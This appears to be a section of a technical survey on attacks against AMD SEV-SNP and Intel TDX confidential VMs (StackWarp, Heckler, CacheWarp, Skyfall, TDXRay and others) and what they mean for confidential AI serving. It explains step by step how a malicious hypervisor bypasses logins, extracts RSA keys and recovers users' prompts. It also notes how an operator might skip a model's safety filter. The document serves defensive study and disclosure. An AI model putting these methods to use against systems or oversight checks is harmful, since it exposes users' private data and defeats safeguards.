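The launch measurement cannot reveal changes to a running guest's memory, because it covers only the initial memory contents, as Dohrmann (2024) notes in *All Your Secrets Belong To Us*. If someone requests another report a week later, AMD's secure processor signs the same measurement again. The four TDX registers for software loaded after launch don't record the change either, because the guest makes no entry in them when an attacker alters data in its memory.

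Attestation therefore assures the customer only that the right software started. The customer depends on the processor's isolation to keep that software running as written and its secrets safe, and the evidence includes little about isolation beyond the TCB version. A customer can refuse a host with a known flaw only if the fix changes something in the evidence.

In the attacks in this section, the hypervisor interferes with the processor cores while they do the guest's ordinary work. These attacks don't need an interposer, a modified BIOS or debug mode, which DDRop and several attacks on AMD's secure start-up switched on to reach running guests.

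### CacheWarp: undoing a guest's writes

Processors have an instruction that empties the cache without writing recent changes back to memory. AMD's chips normally convert it into one that writes them back first, but a hypervisor can turn the conversion off. *CacheWarp* used the unconverted instruction to return parts of a guest's memory to older values.

The hypervisor interrupts the guest and makes the processor save all outstanding changes. It then lets the guest run a little further, interrupts it again and discards selected changes made in between. Suppose a login program stores a 1 for "allowed" and replaces it with 0 when the password is wrong. If the hypervisor discards the 0, the program next reads 1.

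Discarding a write can also make a function return to the wrong address. When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it should continue afterwards. If that write is discarded, an address from an earlier call may still be in the same spot, and the function returns there with its own result. The researchers used this to log in without a password through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote access to Linux machines. They also gained administrator rights through sudo and recovered an RSA private key from an Intel cryptographic library within six seconds.

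CacheWarp develops its attacks on SEV-ES, the version before SEV-SNP, because stopping the guest at the right instruction is easier there. It demonstrates only the RSA attack on SEV-SNP, though both versions have the same flaw. The attacks use the INVD instruction, which raises an error on Intel processors while SGX is on. TDX needs SGX to produce quotes, so CacheWarp does not work against it.

### Heckler: interrupts that change registers

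An interrupt makes a core stop its current program and run operating system code called a handler. Hypervisors have to send interrupts to guests, for example when network data arrives. Most handlers restore the registers when they finish, so the interrupted program carries on unaffected. In *HECKLER*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) looked for handlers with lasting effects.

One such handler serves an interrupt that old 32-bit Linux programs used to request services from the kernel. The kernel reads the number of the requested service from a register and writes its result to the same register. If the hypervisor injects this interrupt while a program is using the register for something else, the kernel overwrites the program's value. For example, a program might store 0 there when a password is wrong and treat any other number as success. An interrupt injected at that moment replaces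 the 0 with another number, so the program accepts the attacker's wrong password.

Heckler bypassed the login checks of OpenSSH and sudo on both SEV-SNP and TDX. On SEV-SNP, it also corrupted the execution of statistical and text-analysis programs written in C, Java and Julia, so the attack can falsify results as well as give access to accounts.

The same group published a related attack on SEV-SNP called WeSee. The researchers call the pair Ahoi attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*. WeSee abuses the exception that an SEV-SNP guest uses to request help from the hypervisor, for instance to reach a device. The guest's handler copies data between the guest and a shared buffer, and a number that encodes the reason for the exception determines what it copies. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hypervisor that forges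 this number can read and overwrite registers and insert code.

### StackWarp: moving the stack pointer

StackWarp, which Zhang's team at the CISPA research centre in Germany published in January 2026, changes a single register, the stack pointer. It needs no injected interrupt and does not tamper with the cache.

A running program keeps local variables, saved registers and return addresses in a region of memory called the stack. The stack pointer holds the address of the most recent entry. A "push" instruction adds an entry and moves the pointer by eight bytes, and a "pop" removes one and moves it back.

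Processors have a stack engine, which saves work by keeping a running total of changes to the stack pointer and applying it when necessary. AMD's cores have an undocumented control bit that turns this engine off. When the engine is off, each push must update the pointer itself.

The flaw appears when two threads share a physical core through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), also called hyperthreading. The control bit applies to both threads, but the core does not synchronise changes to it correctly between them. If the hypervisor, on one thread, turns the engine off while the other thread is partway through a push, the core has already prepared that push for the engine to update the pointer. The data therefore reaches memory, but the pointer does not move. When the engine is turned back on, the core applies the missing change in one step.

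The attack has two stages:

1. The hypervisor pauses the guest and runs its own pushes or pops on the guest's thread, turning the engine off at the right moment. This leaves a missing change of a known size.
2. It resumes the guest and turns the engine back on from the other thread. The core applies the change to the guest's stack pointer.

A single shift can be up to 640 bytes in either direction, and the attacker can combine several.

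For example, suppose a login program calls a function named "check", which calls another named "lookup". Address 200 on the stack stores where "check" should return in the login program, and address 184 stores where "lookup" should return in "check". Just before "lookup" returns, the stack pointer is at 184. If the hypervisor adds 16 to it, "lookup" returns straight to the login program, and the rest of "check" never runs.

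The researchers found the control bit by trial and error. They changed bits in the processor's configuration registers from one thread while an SEV-SNP guest on the other ran tests of almost every ordinary instruction. Many changes crashed the machine, but changing one bit made the guest return to the wrong addresses.

### Four demonstrations

| Target | Effect of the shifted pointer | Successful attempts |
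|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 key in Intel's IPP library | Half of a signature calculation went wrong | 49 of 100 |
| OpenSSH | The server skipped the password comparison | 7 of 10 |
| Sudo | An ordinary user appeared to be the administrator | 16 of 20 |
| Linux kernel | The kernel took its next instructions from addresses the attacker had supplied | 10 of 10 |

The OpenSSH attack works like the login example. The inner function fetches the stored form of the user's password and returns its location, a nonzero number. The login code then uses that number as the result of the password check, where any nonzero value means success. Each attempt finished within eight seconds, and failed attempts did not crash the guest, so an attacker could try again.

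The RSA attack turns one calculation error into a private key. An RSA signature on a message x is

S = x^d mod N, where N = p q

Here d is the private exponent, and p and q are secret prime numbers. To save time, many libraries work out the result modulo p and modulo q separately and then combine the two. If an error spoils only the half modulo p, the faulty signature F still leaves the same remainder as S when divided by q. The difference between them is therefore a multiple of q:

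q = gcd(S − F, N)

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, and computers can find it quickly even for very large numbers. In a toy example, p = 5, q = 11 and N = 55. With x = 2 and d = 27, the correct signature is 18, which leaves remainders of 3 and 7 when divided by 5 and 11. If the fault changes the first remainder to 4, the library produces 29 instead. The two signatures differ by 11, and the gcd of 11 and 55 is 11, which is q. The attacker then divides 55 by 11 to get p.

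The attacker needs the guest to sign the same message twice, once correctly and once with the fault, but doesn't have to know or choose the message. An attempt took less than a tenth of a second, and every usable faulty signature revealed the whole key. Constant-time code doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack corrupts the calculation and doesn't depend on its timing.

The other two demonstrations, against sudo and the kernel, require an attacker who can already run programs in the guest as an ordinary user. The OpenSSH attack can provide this access. Sudo gets the user's ID from the kernel, and an ID of 0 means the administrator. Two small shifts made the kernel return 0 by restoring the wrong saved value. In the kernel attack, a system call copied the attacker's data onto the kernel's stack, and the shift moved the stack pointer to that data. The researchers assumed that the attacker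 already knew where the kernel was in memory.

The 10 out of 10 kernel result is weaker evidence about confidential VMs than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on a Ryzen laptop processor, which they list as unsuitable for the SEV attack. They ran the OpenSSH and sudo attacks against SEV-SNP guests on a fourth-generation EPYC server.

### Which processors, and why the second thread matters

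The team found the synchronisation fault on all eight processors it tested, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Changing the control bit requires the hypervisor's privileges, so the fault is a security problem only where the hypervisor is the attacker. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 server lines as affected, which covers Zen 3 to Zen 5. The team's only Zen 5 chip was a desktop model, so AMD's list is better evidence for Zen 5 servers.

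AMD rated the flaw 4.6 out of 10 on the newer severity scale and 3.2 on the older one. On both scales, AMD scored it as causing no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with a stolen private key.

StackWarp has no effect if the second thread is idle. An operator can disable SMT for the whole server, which reduces its computing capacity somewhat. Zhang told The Hacker News that operators should do this temporarily for confidential VMs with particularly high integrity requirements. AMD has also announced a narrower option, SMT protection, which keeps the second thread idle whenever an SEV-SNP guest runs on the first. The attestation report shows whether SMT protection is on. The standard Linux hypervisor did not support it when the team did its work, so they could not test whether it stops the attack.

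Software inside the guest can limit the damage by using a shadow stack, where the processor keeps a second copy of each return address and stops the program if the two copies differ. This blocks the kernel attack but not the attack on sudo, which alters data rather than return addresses.

The team repeated its search for dangerous bits on an Intel server with a trust domain (TD) running. Some changes crashed the system, but none altered the TD's registers or memory from the other thread.

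### Skyfall: reading leftovers in the cache

A team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall in November 2026. Skyfall reads a guest's data from the first-level cache, the small store closest to each core, without changing how the guest runs. Data in this cache is unencrypted, so ciphertext hiding does not protect it.

This cache is divided into sets, each with several slots called ways. An address determines the set, but the data can be in any of that set's ways. To avoid searching them all, AMD's processors compute a short hash of the address, called a micro-tag, and use it to predict the way. The processor then checks the full address and rejects a wrong prediction.

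Different addresses can share a micro-tag. If the processor made the tag by XORing the two halves of a four-bit address, for example, addresses 1101 and 0010 would share the tag 10, because 11 ⊕ 01 = 10 and 00 ⊕ 10 = 10. If a secret entered the cache through the first address, the processor can wrongly predict that a program reading the second will find its data where the secret is stored. The processor never delivers the secret to the program, but it briefly computes with it, and this can change how long later instructions take. Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws disclosed in July 2025, had shown how to recover data from such timing differences.

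Those earlier attacks used micro-tags made from the virtual addresses that programs use. *SKYFALL* reports that AMD's processors also make micro-tags from physical addresses and from addresses used only inside the processor. A hypervisor can therefore pick one of its own virtual addresses whose micro-tag matches that of data it is not allowed to read.

The data must still be in the cache when the hypervisor looks, and processors with the 2025 fixes normally clear it. According to The Hacker News, the team found that if the hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start running, the processor loads part of the guest's saved state into the cache but skips the usual cleanup.

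The researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test guest in this way. The key passes through the registers only briefly, so they modified the guest's kernel to pause while it was there. They say a real attacker could stop an unmodified guest at the same point with SEV-Step, a toolkit for running SEV guests one instruction at a time. Skyfall can also read guest memory, but only within limits. An attacker targeting the clinic may need only the registers, because the disk key that the clinic sent after checking the attestation report unlocks all its stored records.

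### Single-stepping a trust domain

Several of these attacks require the hypervisor to stop a guest at an exact instruction. On SEV-SNP, it can do this with a very short timer. Running a guest one instruction at a time, called single-stepping, lets the hypervisor count instructions and inspect the caches after each one, though it reveals no data directly.

Intel built a countermeasure into TDX. Every interruption of a TD passes through the TDX module, which measures how long the TD has been running. If the time is suspiciously short, the module runs the TD for a small random number of further instructions before returning control to the hypervisor.

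*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) evades this check by slowing the core. The module measures time with a counter that runs at a constant rate, but the hypervisor controls the core's speed. Suppose the module treats any entry into the TD that lasts under 1,000 ticks as suspicious, and entering the TD and running one instruction takes 500 ticks at full speed. If the hypervisor slows the core to a quarter of that speed, the same work takes 2,000 ticks, and the module detects nothing unusual even though the TD has completed only one instruction.

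Their second technique, StumbleStepping, exploits the countermeasure. To run the TD for a random number of instructions, the module steps it one instruction at a time, and each step leaves traces in the cache that the attacker can observe from another core. The hypervisor can therefore count the instructions, although it cannot choose where the TD stops.

Such counts are enough to attack some cryptographic code. An ECDSA program may have to shorten each signature's secret nonce to the right length. In the versions of wolfSSL and OpenSSL that the researchers studied, the number of instructions this took depended on the nonce. An attacker who learns a little about each of many nonces can calculate the private key.

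*TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) introduced new techniques for single-stepping TDs and for attacking them through the cache. Single-stepping helps the cache attack because a measurement taken after one instruction is much clearer than one taken after thousands. If a program uses a secret to choose an entry in a table, the attacker can see roughly which part of the table that instruction read.

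These attacks on TDX let the hypervisor see patterns of activity in the guest. Whether those patterns reveal a secret depends on how the guest's software is written. AMD's bulletin *TDXRay* (2026), which covers a later study of such leaks, repeats AMD's usual advice to developers, including writing constant-time code. That advice would also help on TDX, but it does not protect against Heckler or StackWarp.

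### Which fixes a customer can check

All these attacks leave the launch measurement unchanged, so an operator who has not installed a fix can still present a correct one. Whether the TCB version exposes that operator depends on where the fix is:

| Attack | Where the fix is | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | Microcode and SEV firmware on Zen 3 | Both version numbers, in the TCB version |
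| Heckler | The guest's own Linux kernel | The measurement of the kernel; the TCB version does not help |
| StackWarp | Microcode | The microcode number, except on EPYC 8004 |
| Skyfall | Microcode | The microcode number, given the right minimum from AMD |
| TDXdown's slowed-core attack | The TDX module | The module's security version, if Intel raised it with the fix |
| StumbleStepping and cache attacks, including TDXploit's | Mainly the guest's own programs | No version number shows that the programs are safe |

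Heckler is the easiest attack for customers to address themselves, because the fix is in the guest kernel, which they choose, and the host cannot withhold it. If the measurement includes the kernel, other users of the service can also check that it is a patched version.

To confirm a microcode fix from an attestation report, a customer needs to know the minimum number to require. AMD added these minimums to its StackWarp bulletin on February 27, 2026, six weeks after the attack became public. An ordinary EPYC 9004 Genoa processor must report at least hexadecimal 56, and the Genoa-X variant at least 51. A customer who applied the lower number to both would accept unpatched Genoa servers, so the rule has to depend on the exact model. AMD gives no number for the EPYC 8004 line, so its customers cannot confirm the fix from a report. AMD's May 2026 bulletin on other EPYC vulnerabilities also lists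 such values.

Requiring a high version number protects a customer only against flaws that the chip maker has already fixed. The CISPA team reported StackWarp to AMD in March 2025, and AMD released the first corrected microcode that July. Between those dates, a customer could have required the newest version of every component and still been assigned a vulnerable server.

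## What the attacks mean for confidential AI serving

A company that runs a large language model for customers can normally see every prompt they send and every answer they receive. Confidential AI serving is meant to prevent this by running the model inside TEEs. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting one step of the process, lists Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies building such services. It adds that cryptographic alternatives, such as computing on encrypted data, are too slow for interactive use. The model usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, but a confidential VM on an ordinary processor receives the prompts, so attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP affect these services.

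### The path of a prompt

Suppose the clinic wants such a service to summarize a patient's notes. Before the clinic connects, the service's guest has to check its GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this check on Nvidia's Hopper generation. The guest sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and evidence about its state. The GPU creates the signing key when it starts, an identity key built into the chip certifies that key, and Nvidia's certificates complete the chain. If the report shows a genuine GPU in confidential mode, the guest can trust it with data.

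The clinic's request then takes this route:

1. The clinic's software gets a quote or attestation report from the guest and checks it.
2. It encrypts the prompt so that only the guest can read it. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, describe a Google toolkit that sets up such a channel and returns the answer through it.
3. The guest decrypts the prompt and converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words.
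4. The guest sends the tokens to the GPU over an encrypted link.
5. The GPU runs the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, the links between them carry encrypted data too, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).
6. The GPU returns its output as tokens. The guest converts them into text and encrypts the answer for the clinic.

Most of the overhead of confidential serving comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU. *πCreds* (2026) reports that many language-model workloads therefore slow down very little.

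The clinic relies on the guest to check the GPU, and it trusts the guest because the quote identifies the guest's software. Some services also pass on the GPU's evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that embeds the GPU's report in the report-data field of the TDX quote, presumably as a hash, since the field holds only 64 bytes. But the link between the GPU and the guest still depends on the processor's signature. If the quote is false, the GPU's report proves only that a genuine Nvidia GPU exists somewhere.

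### How TEE.fail passed Nvidia's checks

Chuang and colleagues showed this with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running ordinary applications in trust domains (TDs). They forged the TDX quote with a PCK stolen from the memory bus. They didn't have to forge an Nvidia report, because they could pass off a genuine one from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They tested two dstack applications, a chat page for a language model and a tool that hosts Jupyter notebooks (interactive programming documents). Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE.

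The GPU's evidence was not linked to the guest. The GPU signs the nonce it receives, but nothing in the procedure that *EnclaveX* describes makes it also sign the identity of the sender. An unprotected machine can therefore pass the nonce to a GPU elsewhere and return the reply, which is called an attestation relay. Honest guest software would not do this, and the quote normally shows that the guest is running honest software. With a forged quote, a machine running other software can pass that check.

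A confidential GPU can't make up for forged processor evidence. Embedding the GPU's report in the quote doesn't stop the attack, because the forger writes the quote. If Nvidia had the GPU sign the guest's key, customers could spot a borrowed report, but an attacker could still attach a genuine GPU to their own unprotected server. The attacker's software would then hold the other end of the encrypted link to the GPU and could read everything that crossed it.

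### TDXRay: reading prompts from memory accesses

An attacker who controls the hypervisor can also recover prompts from a genuine TD without forging anything or opening the server. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, found four ways to see which parts of its memory a TD is using:

| Method | What the hypervisor does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | Asks the TDX module to block the guest's pages, a service meant for managing memory | Which 4-kilobyte page the guest uses next |
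| Load+Probe | Times its own read of a guest address, which returns only zeros | Whether the guest recently read or wrote that 64-byte line |
| TSX-Probe | Puts the same read in a transaction, a group of memory accesses that the processor cancels if they conflict with others | Whether the line is in the core's first-level cache |
| MWAIT-Probe | Puts a core to sleep until something uses a chosen address | When the guest uses that line |

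Load+Probe works because the hypervisor's read conflicts with the guest's cached copy of the line, and the processor takes time to resolve the conflict. A read normally took about 350 clock ticks. On a Xeon 6 processor, it took over 150 ticks longer if the guest had just read the same line, and longer still if the guest had written to it.

The researchers combined page blocking with the cache methods in a tool and used it on tokenization, the step that converts text into tokens. Tokenization usually runs on the CPU even when a GPU runs the model. They targeted llama.cpp, a program for running openly available models. It stores the model's vocabulary in numbered lists. For each piece of text, it calculates a list number and reads that list's entries until it finds a match.

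In one of the paper's examples, "Hello" belongs to list 2,813. The program reads the entry for "PAINT", then the entry for "Hello", and stops. The hypervisor can't read either entry, but it can see which memory lines the guest uses. If it knows where each entry is stored, it can identify the word from the last line in the sequence.

The attacker finds the entries by sending the service their own prompts. They might repeat a word ten times, then twenty times, and look for a page that the guest uses twice as often the second time. Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens fills 2,175 pages, but the attacker needs to find only one token on each page because the positions within a page are known in advance. The search took about six hours and slowed the model roughly tenfold, but the attacker has to repeat it only if the program restarts. The researchers also outline a faster method that needs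 about 120 prompts instead of 4,000.

They then tried to recover 500 one-sentence questions, observing each only once. They had a small commercial language model pick out the prompt from the recovered fragments, and scored the result as

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. If the prompt is "fever" and the attacker recovers "never", one edit in five characters gives a similarity of 80%. A second test used 500 invented customer profiles as prompts, and a detail counted only if it appeared exactly in the raw output.

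| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of recovered questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

A user would hardly notice the attack, because tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds with Gemma 3.

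These figures come from a setting that favoured the attacker. The TD had one core, the models were small and ran on the main processor, and the researchers assumed they had already located the vocabulary. A commercial service that handles many prompts at once would produce a record that is harder to interpret. Hornetz and colleagues argue that moving the model to a GPU would make no difference, since tokenization would stay on the main processor, but they did not test this. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Even a private model usually has a public vocabulary, because most companies start from a public model.

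The researchers expect answers to leak too, when the guest converts output tokens back into text, but they didn't test this. *I Know What You Said* (2025) recovered both prompts and answers through the processor's cache, on computers without a TEE.

Intel replied that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack. Hornetz and colleagues tested one such defence, a vocabulary table whose memory access patterns are indistinguishable for different words. Lookups took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds per token, far less than running the model. *OTRO* proposes a similar design. A customer can tell whether a service uses such a table only if the operator publishes the guest's software and the customer can match it to the launch measurement.

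The team notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. The four methods rely on features of Intel's processors, but services on AMD are not necessarily safer. AMD states that SEV-SNP does not protect against the monitoring of page accesses, and other researchers have carried out cache attacks on AMD guests.

### Prompts, weights and proof of the model

Customers want to keep their prompts and answers private. A company that sends its model to somebody else's servers also wants to protect the weights. And a customer may want proof that the service runs the promised model, or that a safety filter checks every answer. The attacks in the earlier sections threaten these in different ways:

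| Attack | Access needed | Prompts and answers | Model weights | Proof of what is running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key (TEE.fail on Intel, BadFuse on AMD's Milan) | Control of one suitable server anywhere, and a way to receive the customer's traffic | Exposed | Exposed if the owner releases them to the forger | Forged |
| False measurement through the memory bus (DDRop on TDX, Battering RAM on older AMD servers) | Hypervisor, and a board in the server | Exposed | Exposed | Forged |
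| Corrupted secure start-up (RMPocalypse, BreakFAST on AMD) | Hypervisor | Exposed | Exposed | Forged |
| TDXRay | Hypervisor, and the ability to send prompts | Prompts exposed, answers probably | Not shown | Unaffected |
| StackWarp on AMD | Hypervisor | Exposed if the attacker logs in to the guest | Exposed in the same way | Evidence stays valid, but the software may misbehave |

An attacker who breaks into a service can read prompts only while customers are sending them. Weights are the same in every copy of the model, so an attacker needs to obtain them only once. The owner typically encrypts the weights and releases the key after checking a quote, so a single forged quote can be enough to get the key. An attacker who can read a running guest's memory can copy the weights as the guest loads them. On GPU servers, that memory also holds the guest's keys for the link to the GPU.

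Proving which model is running takes more than a launch measurement, because the weights are usually loaded after launch. The guest's software has to measure them and include the result in the evidence. *PAL*M* (2026) presents such a system, which uses TDX and confidential GPUs to attest properties of generative models.

Here the customer's main suspect is the service's operator, who might advertise a large model and run a cheaper one, or claim to use a safety filter and leave it out. An operator with its own servers already has all the access listed in the table. It might also bypass a filter without forging evidence. StackWarp made a login program skip its password comparison, and the same attack might skip a filter's check, though StackWarp did not test this.

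### Who holds the machines

The same attack can be realistic against one service and far-fetched against another, depending largely on who can open the servers:

| Service | Processor technology | Who has physical access | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP for the servers that phones connect to | Google | Google's Titan security chips and its own AI chips |
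| WhatsApp's Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP | Meta | Nvidia's confidential GPUs, outside relay companies, public logs |
| GPUs rented from many hosts | Intel TDX in the system described above | The owner of each server | Nvidia's confidential GPUs, repeated attestation |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, original version | Apple's own chips | Apple | Apple's software and published code |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel TDX | Google | Nvidia's confidential GPUs, Titan chips, a ledger of approved hardware |

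Google's service handles AI requests from Pixel phones. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the phone connects to an AMD-based server that has passed attestation. Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief* explains that this server checks the machines that run the model before opening encrypted channels to them, which Google calls transitive trust. As with GPUs, the phone's assurance about everything beyond the AMD guest depends on that guest, and anyone who can read the guest's memory can read the prompts.

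Google runs the hypervisor and owns the building, so users have to trust Google not to carry out these attacks and to keep others from doing so. Google says in *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* that it relies on the physical security of its data centers to help protect its systems. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, but the SEV-SNP platform was outside the scope, so the review provides little information about how exposed the service is to attacks on AMD's processors.

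Google's newer hardware still depends on AMD. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the TPU 8tx, Google's first confidential AI chip, is paired with AMD Zen 5 servers. Those servers support ciphertext hiding, but RMPocalypse, BreakFAST and StackWarp also affect Zen 5.

WhatsApp's system combines SEV-SNP guests with Nvidia's confidential GPUs in Meta's data centers. NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries and concluded that the feature's enforceable guarantees depend mainly on those two technologies. Trail of Bits found 28 issues before launch, eight of them severe, including the missing nonce described earlier.

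Meta has tried to limit what an attacker could gain. It routes requests through relays that hide who sent them, run by outside companies such as Fastly and Cloudflare. An attacker who had compromised one of 500 servers might see one request in 500, but couldn't direct a chosen person's messages to that server. NCC Group considers such targeted attacks infeasible as long as Meta doesn't collude with the outside companies.

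Services that rent GPUs from many independent hosts are the most exposed, because each host has all the access that TEE.fail requires. In the system described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, each guest must pass attestation before it receives the key to its encrypted disk, and must then produce new evidence about every 72 minutes. These checks catch a host that replaces the guest with unapproved software, but a host with a stolen PCK can sign a new forged quote each time.

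Customers often reach such hosts through another company. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* advertises confidential GPU inference through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A buyer there should find out what the attestation evidence covers, because Chutes, another provider, warns in *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* that some competitors attest only the processor, which leaves the weights and data on the GPU exposed to the host. According to Chuang and colleagues, projects of this kind seem to have moved since TEE.fail towards checking a machine's location, as Proof of Cloud does, or accepting only listed processors.

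### Apple's own chips, and then Intel's

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It originally ran only on Apple's chips, in Apple's data centers. The attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP don't apply to those machines, but users have to trust one company for the chip, the software and the building. An outside auditor has examined how Apple prepares the machines for service, according to Apple's page on its Private Cloud Compute audits.

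Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a software flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, even though the system runs on Apple's own hardware. It was a path traversal flaw, a type of bug that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The researcher received a $150,000 award.

In June 2026, Apple announced that its most demanding requests, including complex reasoning, would run on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan chip. Part of Apple's service now depends on TDX, which TEE.fail, DDRop and TDXRay have broken.

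Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect the host's software, among other components. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of that software for this purpose. Apple also keeps a public, tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires evidence from at least two independent vendors. It keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential VM, away from outside input.

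These measures should stop an attacker who has only a PCK stolen from a server at home, because that server is not in the record and the attacker has no evidence from the second vendor. They also make TDXRay harder to use, since it requires changes to the host's software that inspection and attestation are meant to reveal. They offer less protection against DDRop, because a board fitted to an approved server changes neither the hardware record nor the software measured at start-up. Apple therefore depends on Google's guards to keep such boards out. Apple planned to phase in the protections over the summer of 2026, so early requests may have had fewer of them.

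### One stolen key, two services

Suppose an attacker buys a TDX server, extracts its PCK and can intercept the clinic's connection. Two AI services run identical software and publish the expected measurement. One accepts any genuine Intel processor, while the other accepts only the 1,000 machines on its list, identified by their PCK certificates. The attacker sends the clinic a forged quote containing the right measurement, the clinic's nonce and a hash of the attacker's public key.

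| The clinic's check | Any genuine processor | Listed machines only |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signature lead to Intel's root authority? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the TCB version current? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the measurement and nonce correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this machine's certificate on the list? | Not checked | No |
| Result | The clinic sends its prompt to the attacker | The clinic ends the connection |

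The attacker can't copy a listed machine's certificate into the quote, because they don't have the matching PCK, and they can't alter their own certificate, because Intel signed it. A key from any suitable TDX server is enough to attack the first service. To attack the second, they have to extract the key from one of the 1,000 listed machines, which means opening a server in a guarded building. They can then use that key from anywhere until someone removes the machine from the list.

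The list protects the clinic only from outsiders. A dishonest operator can tap one of its own servers and leave it on the list. Publishing the list wouldn't reveal this, because a tapped server keeps the same certificate.

A customer who rents TDX guests from Google Cloud may also find it hard to get a reliable list of the processors Google owns. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Google doesn't add its own signature to the guests' quotes, so the customer needs Google to identify its processors separately.

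## How vendors and operators have responded

Intel and AMD usually release a fix if a hypervisor can carry out an attack on confidential VMs in software. If the attack requires opening the server, they usually reply that it is outside the product's threat model, the published description of the attackers the product should resist.

In this table, "in scope" means AMD released a fix without disclaiming the attack. The last column shows when AMD released the fix, which can be months before operators install it.

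| Attack | Made public | Access needed | Vendor's ruling | Fix | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | Hypervisor, and one visit to alter a memory module | Out of scope, but AMD fixed it | Alias check at start-up | By September 2025 |
| Battering RAM | September 30, 2025 | Hypervisor, and a board in the server | Out of scope | None | |
| WireTap | September 30, 2025 | Control of the host, and a board in the server | Out of scope | None | |
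| RMPocalypse | October 13, 2025 | Hypervisor | In scope | Firmware | By October 2025 |
| TEE.fail | October 28, 2025 | Control of the host, and a board in the server | Out of scope | None | |
| StackWarp | January 15, 2026 | Hypervisor | In scope | Microcode | July 14, 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 14, 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | In scope | Firmware | November 26 to December 15, 2025 |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Control of the host and its flash chip | No action necessary | None | |
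| DDRop | September 2026 | Hypervisor, and a board in the server | Falls under the existing exclusion of physical attacks | None known | |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | In scope | SEV firmware | August 12, 2026 |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | In scope | Microcode | August 12, 2026 |

### What the vendors said about physical attacks

The Battering RAM team told Intel and AMD about its attack in February 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and both companies responded publicly on the day it came out. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because its white paper on SEV-SNP excludes attacks of this kind. Four weeks later, it gave the same reason for not addressing TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Arm, which has its own confidential VM technology,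 also considers physical attacks out of scope, The Hacker News reports.

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM together, writing that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against an attacker with physical access. It therefore does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for either attack. When Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, Intel announced that the attack did not change its position.

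In the same statement, made almost a year before DDRop became public, Intel thanked two employees of the security company Fortanix for describing a similar potential attack, in which an interposer can replay old data. Intel placed that attack out of scope too. De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed DDRop to Intel and AMD in advance.

Nvidia's position is less clear than Intel's or AMD's. Chuang's team notified all three companies between April and August 2025. CyberInsider reported that they acknowledged the findings and were considering mitigations and changes to their threat models, but neither Intel nor AMD announced any such change in its statement on TEE.fail.

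The Hacker News (2025) relays advice that customers run servers in physically secure places and choose cloud providers accordingly. The TEE.fail researchers recommend changing software so that its secrets don't produce repeating ciphertext, though they expect this to be expensive. The Hacker News (2025) also reports that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

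AMD sometimes fixes attacks that it considers out of scope, as it did with BadRAM. Muyan Shen, who co-wrote BadFuse, reported another, which lets an attacker with physical access run code on the secure processor. AMD calls this outside the threat model but released firmware against it in November and December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. A field in the attestation report shows whether a server has the fix.

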